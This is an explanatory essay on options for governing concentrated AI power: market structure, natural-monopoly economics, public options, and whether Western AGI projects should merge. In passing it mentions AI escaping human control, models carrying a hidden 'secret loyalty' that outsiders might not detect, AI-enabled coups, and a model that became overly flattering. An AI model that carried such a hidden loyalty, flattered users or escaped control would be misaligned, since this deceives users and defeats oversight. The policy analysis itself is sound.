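# Ways to govern concentrated AI power besides competition

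## What concentrated AI power is and what options exist

Concentrated AI power is control by a small number of companies, governments or individuals over frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and governments can pressure the companies that work in their countries.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the worry in terms of labour. Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. Amazon, for example, takes 1.5 million people to run. If AI systems can do the work instead, whoever controls the best systems can get large things done without persuading anyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, meaning it can arise from the way AI fits into an economy even when no single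 system behaves badly.

One common answer to concentrated AI power is to keep many developers competing so that none can dominate. Another is to merge the leading efforts into one project under public control. Regulation, audits, public ownership and several other measures fall between these two options.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

A developer needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and weights are easily copied, so most leading developers keep theirs secret and sell access to these closed models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. According to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry,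 the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the hacking and cyber-defence abilities that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models therefore give the public abilities close to the frontier, but not the means to build the next generation of models.

Those means are mostly money for compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. These figures rest on press reports, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A data centre that draws one gigawatt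 of power costs about $38 billion up front. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the data-centre hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting avoids the up-front cost, but it makes a developer the customer of another powerful firm, sometimes a direct rival.

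Research staff cost less than chips but are still a major expense. In an older study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI put staff at 29 to 49 percent of development cost and hardware at 47 to 67 percent. Much of the staff's work is finding out which ideas work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. A follower who learns what worked could in principle avoid much of that expense. Denain and Wu therefore expected final runs to take a larger share of the research budgets of two smaller Chinese firms. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax but only 12.3 percent at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle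 the question. Still, it may be that very few firms can afford to lead while more can afford to follow a few months behind. Whether the costs make AI a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, is a separate question for economic theory.

### Three kinds of concentration

People who complain of concentration in AI may mean that there are too few firms. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an industry in which the supply chain, the economics of development and the belief that bigger models are better all favour established technology companies.

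They may instead mean that too few people decide inside each firm. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, warns in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that decisions in "a handful of boardrooms" could shape AI everywhere. The best-known case dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had set up the board as a check on commercial pressure. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought it had become the opposite, with five unaccountable people acting on secret information and giving no detailed reasons until employees threatened to leave en masse (quoted in Fortune, 2023). More rivals for OpenAI would not have given more people a say in that decision. The employees did act as a check, because the company could not run without them, but that may not last. Hadshar expects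 AI systems to replace more and more of the staff in such organisations, and those systems could not threaten to resign.

The third possibility is a government that can command the firms. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 export-control statute as the likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. A senior Commerce Department official later told a congressional committee that no other agencies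 had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A small group within the government may therefore have made the decision.

State command also has limits. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that states can regulate markets and cut off strategic inputs such as chips, but their authority no longer matches where power over AI lies. State policy also changes with elections. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce them.

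### Raising prices and deciding for others

Market power is a company's ability to charge more, or deliver less, than it could if it faced strong competition. If only one company sold a model good enough for professional programming and it doubled the subscription price, its customers would have to pay more, use less or go without. They would be worse off, and a second seller would largely solve the problem. The Civitas Institute warns of this kind of harm when it says that dominant AI firms could charge higher prices for inferior products.

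The June order was different because it cut foreign customers off from Mythos 5 no matter what they were willing to pay. Anthropic had several strong competitors at the time and no dominant position to abuse. Some users could switch to another supplier, but competition helped less than one might expect because OpenAI also limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic at the end of June, after the company accepted conditions on security and reporting, but kept the option of reimposing them. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch".

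Companies hold a milder version of the same power. A developer uses its terms of service to decide which research its model may assist, what content is acceptable and who loses an account. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance, because the rules are private but work much like public ones. Marciniak sees the greatest danger to people's rights in the combination of four conditions, rather than in size as such: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Competition acts directly on only one of these, by making the provider easier to replace, so rival companies can all still refuse to explain why they closed an account. The most extreme form of concentrated AI power is the use of AI to seize political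 power outright.

### Competition is not the same as pluralism

Competition is rivalry among developers for customers, money and staff. Pluralism means that several independent bodies hold enough power to check one another, whether or not they compete in a market. The two often occur together. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists what would be lost if the Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) merged. There would be fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, less pressure to sell good systems widely, and fewer centres of power independent of the US government.

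But a market can have competition with rather little pluralism. Marciniak observes that a choice of several models may conceal reliance on one cloud provider or chip supplier. Companies can even depend on their competitors. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX develops its own frontier models and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that rents capacity from a competitor can still undercut its prices, but is less able to resist it in a serious conflict. Competition also adds little pluralism when all the rival firms must obey the same ministry.

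Pluralism is also possible without competition. Courts, parliaments, independent auditors and newspapers don't sell AI models, but each can stop or expose a company that does. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) bases its scheme on such checks among the people, the state, businesses and AI systems. More contentiously, it treats AI systems as a fourth actor in society. It distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. This list can be useful even to readers who doubt that an AI system is an actor, because market share captures little beyond economic power.

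One advantage of competition over designed checks is that it works without any official having to act, because a company that neglects its customers loses them to a rival. Forethought considers a single project constrained by rules, transparency duties and limits on its authority, and objects that such restraints would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A government that has promised to restrain itself can change its mind. The same objection applies to most of the other alternatives to competition, since they also need somebody to keep enforcing them.

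### The range of options

Naam, a technology writer, puts the two poles simply. In the "Singleton" vision, safety comes from one extremely powerful AI that the most trustworthy people have designed well. In the "Plural" vision it comes from giving almost everyone access to capable systems, so that no one can overpower the rest. Naam favours the plural world. Most actual proposals are less pure, and they can be put in a rough order, from those that leave developers alone to those that absorb them:

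- An unregulated market leaves every decision to the developers, their investors and their customers.
- Competition policy keeps the market and blocks mergers and exclusive deals that would leave too few rivals in it.
- Binding company charters keep ownership private but tie the directors to a purpose besides profit, as in a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose.
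- External audits let a body independent of the developer assess its systems and practices with access to non-public information.
- Regulation places legal duties on developers, up to the utility-style rules, familiar from networks and platforms, that Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would adapt to AI.
- Shared access gives outsiders, for instance legislators and auditors, the use of capabilities that a developer would otherwise keep to itself.
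- Public shareholding gives citizens, through the state or a fund, a part of the companies' profits and perhaps a vote.
- Public compute and public models add a public option, a service from a public body that people may choose alongside the private ones.
- A public-private partnership brings companies and allied governments into a joint project that takes over the largest training runs.
- A single state project merges frontier development under one government or a group of them.

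Advocates of a public option have different aims. Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, wants it to counterbalance private firms and set a standard for them, not replace them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, asks for a research commons with enough money to compete, so that private companies do not decide which researchers may work at the frontier.

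Near the other end, there is little difference between sharing power and concentrating it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership led by the United States and its allies, and concedes that this would take the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

The order is rough because a strict charter may bind a company more tightly than a weak law, and because governments can combine most of these measures. Moving along it also doesn't necessarily reduce concentration. Hadshar warns that stronger government oversight may make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so. The Civitas Institute sees the opposite danger, that the fewer firms there are, the easier regulatory capture becomes, in which rules are bent to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

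### Four things a measure can spread

"Spreading power" is too vague a goal to judge a measure by, because a measure can spread control over decisions, information, access to capabilities, or income, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others.

Control over decisions is the ability to approve, change or stop what a developer does, for example through a board seat, a veto or a licence that an agency can withdraw. Information is knowledge of what the developer's models can do, how the developer uses them and what has gone wrong. Access to capabilities is the ability to use the models oneself. Income is a share of the money made from them.

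Access to AI, information about it, control over it and a share of its profits don't always go together. OpenAI's products reach around a billion people, so access to at least some capabilities is very wide, but those users have no say over the next model and no share in the profits. An auditor may learn a company's secrets without being able to halt a release, and a public fund with non-voting shares would collect dividends without having a say in decisions. A board can also have full authority but too little information to use it well.

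Policy lists tend to cover the four unevenly. Hadshar's list includes contracts that stop any one party from gaining too much influence, wider access to the best systems, mandatory transparency and protection for whistleblowers. It doesn't include income, although Hadshar's account of the danger begins partly with money moving from workers to the owners of capital. A measure that addresses only one of the four may still be worth having, but its supporters should not claim that it addresses the others.

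### What kinds of evidence there are

The case for each of these options rests mostly on argument and analogy. Economists can work out what follows from assumptions about costs and rivalry, but theory can't show whether those assumptions hold for AI. Strategic arguments depend on several effects that nobody has measured. Forethought calls its comparison of one project with several a rough research note and thinks it "very unclear" whether merging the projects would be good or bad. It published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), on a project shared among governments, as something closer to work in progress. Threat analysis can show how a small group might seize power and where a safeguard would interrupt the attempt, but not how likely such an attempt is.

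Market measurement looks firmer, but the result depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, finds that frontier models are spread across many developers but, by nationality, heavily concentrated in two countries. Expert surveys have a similar weakness. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, one comment treats as "fairly conclusive" the fact that the ten largest companies make up 38 percent of the S&P 500 share index. That figure measures stock-market value and doesn't show who decides what the models do.

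Historical precedents show how institutions have shared control of other technologies, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of an "analogy trap," in which each comparison, whether with a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, highlights some features of AI and hides others. They grant that lawmakers normally learn by analogy, often successfully. Analysis of draft laws can establish what a text would permit, but not how an agency would enforce it. Measures already in use provide the most direct evidence, but also the shortest record, only a few years long. Hadshar says of the extreme forms of concentration, "We don't know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything."

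## Economic theory on whether AI tends towards monopoly

Some markets end up with a single seller even when nobody breaks a rule. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could, so a second company starts at a disadvantage. If frontier AI is such a market, a policy of keeping many developers competing has to overcome the cost advantage of a single firm. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether it is, and much depends on how cheaply a second developer can catch up.

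### The cost condition and a worked example

Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce a quantity Q. The standard test, which Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, take from the economist William Baumol, is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Economists call costs subadditive when one firm can produce a given amount at a lower total cost than two firms that each produce part of it. This usually happens when a firm pays a high fixed cost once and a low marginal cost for each further unit.

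In an invented example, training a model costs $2 billion, each unit of use costs $1 to serve, and customers want 4 billion units a year. One firm serving the whole market spends $6 billion, or $1.50 a unit. Two firms that each train a model and serve half the market spend $8 billion together, or $2.00 a unit. The two firms are also unlikely to keep sharing the market. If their models are identical, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1, and at that price neither recovers its $2 billion. One of them leaves the market, and the survivor can then charge well over $1.50.

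Now suppose that the second firm waits, and matches the leader's model six months later for only $0.2 billion.

| Who supplies a year's demand of 4 billion units | Total cost | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | $6.0 billion | $1.50 |
| Two equal firms, each paying $2 billion for training | $8.0 billion | $2.00 |
| A leader and a cheap follower, half the market each | $6.2 billion | $1.55 (leader $2.00, follower $1.10) |

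The market is still a natural monopoly by the strict test, since one firm can serve it for $6.0 billion and two would need $6.2 billion. With a constant cost per unit, any fixed cost above zero is enough to meet that test. But a second firm now wastes only $0.2 billion, down from $2 billion, and once the follower arrives, the leader can't charge much more than $1.10 without losing customers. The leader's six months alone therefore matter a great deal. At the same rate of demand, it sells 2 billion units in that time, enough to recover the whole training cost if customers will pay $2.00 each.

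The assumption that cost per unit is constant may fail. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can supply all the world's ping-pong balls until it reaches capacity. A second firm may then be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. In the example, two firms become cheaper than one if a single firm has to spend more than $2 on each unit beyond the first 2 billion. A chip shortage that raised everyone's costs equally would not make two firms cheaper than one.

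The test for natural monopoly is simple but hard to apply, because firms don't publish their cost curves. McNish (2026) complains that economists and lawyers have turned natural monopoly into a "unicorn", something they can describe in theory but never find, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly.

### Why AI might tip towards one supplier

Narechania (2022) argues in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that machine learning has the same cost pattern as the railways, electric grids and telephone networks that governments came to regulate. Training a model takes far more computing than answering a query, so the average cost per query falls as the number of queries grows.

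Narechania's other argument concerns network effects, which exist when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone is the simplest case, because every new subscriber is someone else to call. With AI models, the effect comes through data instead. The developer of the first application in a market gets real customers' questions before any rival does and trains on them. The product improves, which brings in more customers and more data. A small early lead could then grow until even a well-funded newcomer could not close it.

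Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Many applications compete with each other, but they run on models from a few developers, and those developers depend on a few cloud companies and chip makers. Google works in all four layers. A company in that position could charge rival applications more for its model than it charges its own, or refuse to serve them.

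This is also why Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models will solve the problem. Running such a model for millions of people takes data centres, and the companies that rent them out may be selling a competing model. As a warning, they cite Amazon, which in 2019 launched a cloud service based on MongoDB, an open-source database, and so profited from other people's work.

### Why they want rules in advance

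Antitrust law already forbids many abuses of a dominant position. Narechania and Sitaraman still prefer rules that apply before any abuse occurs, partly because American courts have made suits over such abuses hard to win.

If a cloud company sold its own model below cost until a start-up failed, the start-up could sue for predatory pricing, but to win it would have to show that the cloud company was likely to recoup its losses later. The Supreme Court doubts that companies often attempt predatory pricing. The cloud company could instead charge the start-up a high price for computing while selling its own model cheaply. Internet providers once sued AT&T over similar pricing, because it sold them wholesale lines and competed with them for retail customers. They lost because the Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale. Lower courts have sometimes required a monopolist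 to share an "essential facility" that rivals cannot replicate, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed that doctrine.

Lawsuits are also slow and deal with one defendant at a time. An application company may hesitate to sue the firm whose model it runs on. Narechania and Sitaraman add a political reason for acting early, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to block them. They think the basic structure of AI supply is already stable enough to regulate, even if the products change quickly.

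### What each tool would change for an AI company

Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred US railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to keep them from favouring their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider separating cloud computing from the layers above it. Google would then have to split the business that rents out data centres from the one that sells its Gemini models. The rule is blunt but easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in.

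Under a non-discrimination rule, Google could keep both but would have to offer rival developers the same terms as its own developers. The rule could also apply to models. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. A duty of equal access would prohibit this. But someone would have to monitor prices, queues and technical terms continually, which is much harder than checking who owns what.

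Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. The equivalent for AI might be a common programming interface, so that a business could replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rewriting its software. A more ambitious rule would have competitors train a shared model while each kept its own data, a method called federated learning, so that all of them would benefit from improvements from any one company's user data.

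Utility-style price rules allow one firm to dominate but limit what it can charge. The lone firm in the worked example breaks even at $1.50, so a regulator might allow that plus a reasonable return. At $1.00 more people would use the model, but the firm could not cover the cost of training it. For a real developer, the regulator would also have to decide how many failed experiments customers should pay for. Such regulation often comes with licences that restrict who may enter a market, which Sitaraman and Narechania discuss in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A licence can prevent wasteful duplication and require its holder to serve customers who are expensive to serve as well as those who are cheap. It also protects the holder from competitors, so this is the tool most likely to leave a single company in charge.

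A public option would let private developers set their own prices but give customers an alternative. If a public cloud rented out computing at a set rate, private clouds would struggle to charge much more for the same service. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a programme that merely buys computing from the dominant companies for researchers would strengthen those companies. They also suggest cooperatives, in which the users of a cloud or a model own it and share any profit.

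### A forecast and its revision

In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, and Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users judge competing answers. The top model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. Many observers said prices barely covered the cost of serving customers.

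Korinek and Vipra still warned that the market could become concentrated. Competitors in search, social networks and other digital platforms also lost money for years before most of them dropped out. Spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year, and as models become more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. A growing market has room for more, but Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the market or the costs would grow faster.

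In the worked example, if firms can charge $2.00, each unit contributes $1 towards training, so 4 billion units support two developers with training costs of $2 billion each. If training costs triple while demand only doubles, two firms would each earn $4 billion towards training costs of $6 billion, so the market could support only one. If demand also triples, both can stay.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a report from the policy research institute RAND, applies a more formal test. It sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapts them to how developers produce models, and applies them to the market at the time. Such a test may date quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite the report among several warnings of monopoly and object that all of them came before two important changes: a new way of training models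 to reason, and the success of cheap open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek in China.

### The fast-follower argument

Goldstein and Salib agree that training is expensive and answering queries is cheap, but they argue that the fixed cost should be judged relative to the demand it opens up. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. This comparison understates the fixed cost because it counts one training run and leaves out the other research behind it, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

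Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a developer content to come second can spend far less than the leader. Epoch AI researchers estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with compute, so a slightly weaker model needs much less of it. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a competitor could have waited a few years and built a second line cheaply. They concede that the second line would still be wasteful, strictly speaking, but the waste would soon be too small to matter.

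However, falling costs alone don't cut a follower's training bill from $2 billion to $0.2 billion in six months. At the Epoch rate, the bill falls to about $1.2 billion in that time and takes more than two years to reach $0.2 billion. The follower in the worked example would need to save most of the money in another way, such as by accepting a weaker model or learning from the leader's work.

Critics say that DeepSeek's figure omits the cost of working out how to build V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure omits this too, and that anyone can now repeat the method for about $5 million. But that is possible because DeepSeek published the method. Korinek and Vipra observe that most AI labs shared their findings quite freely before ChatGPT and have since become more secretive. How cheaply rivals can follow may therefore depend on what companies choose to reveal, as well as on the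 technology.

Followers also need chips and data centres. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude those markets from their argument and say they are agnostic about whether monopolies will last there. Even if they are entirely right about models, much of the case for regulating the cloud could still hold.

Speed aside, they also point out that the cost condition treats all units as alike. But some people prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may keep paying for both models even if one firm could serve everyone more cheaply.

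### Learning without users' data

The data argument was more convincing when models improved mainly by training on more human text. Goldstein and Salib say the main method is now reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A developer gives the model a hard mathematics problem, lets it try many times, and adjusts the weights to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce resources are then good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which engineers can build without customers. Training on users' preferences can do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models became too flattering.

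Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the methods that strengthen network effects. They mean systems that keep learning from real-world use, whereas Goldstein and Salib mean practice in environments built for the purpose. Goldstein and Salib accept that learning from real-world use may become important again. A model learning an electrician's work, for example, might have to watch real jobs by video and direct a human's hands. But they doubt that the amount of data would be the scarce factor even then.

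Present evidence favours the sceptics in this dispute. Korinek and Vipra, who worry more about monopoly, also find that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, provided each extra batch of data adds little enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise calls the fear of data-driven monopoly overstated. But entry is still expensive even with weaker network effects, because firms must build environments and run millions of attempts. The new method may therefore replace an advantage in data with one in compute and engineers.

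### Profits that pay for research

Goldstein and Salib's third argument is that a little market power may encourage innovation. It draws on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. Innovation is greatest at an intermediate level of competition, because companies have little reason to fund inventions that competitors will copy at once, and little reason to improve if they have no competitors. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be close to that level, with about four firms at the frontier earning high profits for a few months before followers compete those profits away.

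They therefore consider utility-style price rules the worst of the proposed tools. Even leading experts disagree about which research will work, and a regulator who set prices and quality would have to pick a direction. They object less to tools that add competitors, but expect little from a public developer, which would have to bid for the same engineers and chips, unless it pursued a goal that the market neglects. They think cooperatives would have no profits to share while companies spend everything on research. If a natural monopoly did emerge, they would advise doing nothing for now.

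This argument is in tension with the one about fast followers. The leader in the worked example recovers its $2 billion by charging $2.00 for six months. If the follower needed only three months, the leader would have to charge $3.00, and some customers would refuse. Faster, cheaper imitation therefore weakens the incentive to pay for developing frontier models. Goldstein and Salib's argument requires a delay that is neither too short nor too long, but they offer no measurement to show that the current delay falls in that range.

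Narechania and Sitaraman also appeal to innovation, but they focus further down the supply chain. They point to "kill zones", areas of business where investors won't fund a start-up because a dominant platform would crush it. Frontier AI companies' profits may pay for better models while their power over customers discourages new applications. That would be a reason to prefer equal-access rules to price caps.

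### When a six-month lead is decisive

So far a lead has meant a temporary period of high prices. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that drafts contracts, but perhaps not for one that does AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models makes the fastest progress on the next ones. The leader pulls away unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, its models improve themselves without human help, and the lab ends up with a large monopoly.

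The same delay in months can mean very different gaps in ability. If ability, on some scale, doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every month, that follower has less than 2 percent. Its product may still be cheap, but few customers would accept it as a substitute, so it no longer holds down the leader's price.

GPT-4's lead did not grow in this way, since many developers overtook it within about a year. But GPT-4 could do much less research than its successors, so this is weak evidence about whether their leads will grow. Cost theory can't answer that question, because it takes the speed of progress as given.

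A leader might also keep its best model for itself. Competitors would then have less to learn from, and neither a price cap nor number portability would help with a product that is not on sale. Korinek and Vipra instead propose addressing the feedback loop by requiring companies to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools. They add that companies may have to be less open if the models become dangerous enough.

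### Low prices and political power

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to market power, and they say it reveals little about other kinds of power or who will hold them. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, with four AI companies having automated about 6 percent of it. Competition is so fierce that each company earns a profit of only 1 percent on $10 trillion of revenue. By an economist's measure these companies have no market power, yet Goldstein and Salib describe them as "immensely powerful". A country that ran its hospitals on one of the four could still be cut off, as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026.

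Korinek and Vipra expect that a monopoly over AI able to do any cognitive work would give its owner unprecedented power, well beyond the economy. But preventing a monopoly might not prevent that kind of power, because a company may become indispensable to a government even while it has competitors.

In the worked example, a second developer adds $0.50 to the average cost of a unit if it trains from scratch, and $0.05 if it is a cheap follower. Someone who cared only about prices would consider that extra cost a waste, but someone who cared about pluralism might gladly pay it, though only if the second developer could act independently of the first.

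## Strategic arguments for many AI projects, for one, and for mixed structures

A second developer can act as a check on the first, but it also gives the first someone to race. Merging companies that are racing to build a dangerous technology might make everyone safer, but it would leave one organisation with few others powerful enough to restrain it. Whether merging is worthwhile depends on several opposing effects, and nobody has measured most of them.

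### One Western project or several

Forethought's analysis of this choice, by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one Western project to build AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do) with having several. It considers racing, the concentration of power, and information security, which here mainly means preventing theft of the model weights.

The most obvious argument for merging AI projects is that it could reduce racing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A single project would have no Western competitor to take its customers. Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it appears, because teams inside one project may still race each other and because governments could regulate several projects instead of merging them. Competition can also produce "races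 to the top", in which a company may sell a safer product, publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or search its rivals' systems for faults.

Races to the top work only if customers want safety and can recognise it. A business will avoid a model that deletes its files, but it has much less reason to avoid one that harms strangers. The Safety Report gives the example of faked intimate images, whose victims are usually not the developer's customers.

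A merger would also affect the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might speed up the United States now and give it enough of a lead that it could slow down later, when the systems become most dangerous. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might also respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to slow the United States down. And a government that had merged its industry to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

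### Power and security in a single project

A merged project would inherit the resources of all its former rivals. Forethought also expects it to be closer to the US government, because the President can work closely with one project more easily than with five. The project would gain access to state resources beyond AI and, with no competitors, could keep its best systems for itself. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier, partly because fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

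How much a merger would worsen the concentration of power depends on how concentrated power would be without one. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that five projects in one country are fewer than five independent centres of power.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke attacks earlier. If it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. Instead of merging the projects, governments could protect several companies or require them to meet a high security standard themselves. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to persist and would have a stronger motive to try.

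### A tentative verdict against merging

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They doubt it would greatly reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, or make the United States much more likely to reach AGI before China.

This guess depends heavily on how one weighs the dangers. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 percent, and say that many others put it higher. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a good deal of concentrated power to reduce that risk modestly. Hadshar and Davidson also assume that governments can regulate the worst effects of racing between companies, which they say could be wrong.

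They are more confident that the quality of an arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable public institution, and several projects could operate under good rules or useless ones. Unfortunately, the good versions of both are probably achievable only in the same circumstances, since both require a competent US government.

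Some supporters of a merger say it will happen anyway, so it would be better to start early and design it well. Forethought doubts this. Rising training costs may reduce the number of projects without reducing it to one, if revenue is large enough to support a second. Governments can also get involved through defence contracts and partnerships without taking over the whole industry.

### A formal model of the race

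The case for merging is stronger if rivalry makes developers much more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

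A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the largest possible difference in skill is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

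s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams mean less safety because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With many competitors, it probably won't win, so carelessness harms it less on average. But cutting corners on safety still improves its chance of winning by the same small amount.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking enough risk.

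The formulas give these risks of disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two reduces the risk in every row, but making the teams less hostile can reduce it nearly as much. With five teams that know everyone's capability, halving *e* lowers the risk from 67 to 45 percent, while removing three teams lowers it to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

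Extra teams can make the race safer. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Here only weak teams take risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The table also suggests that information is dangerous, which would count against making AI companies more open. However, teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot react to what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

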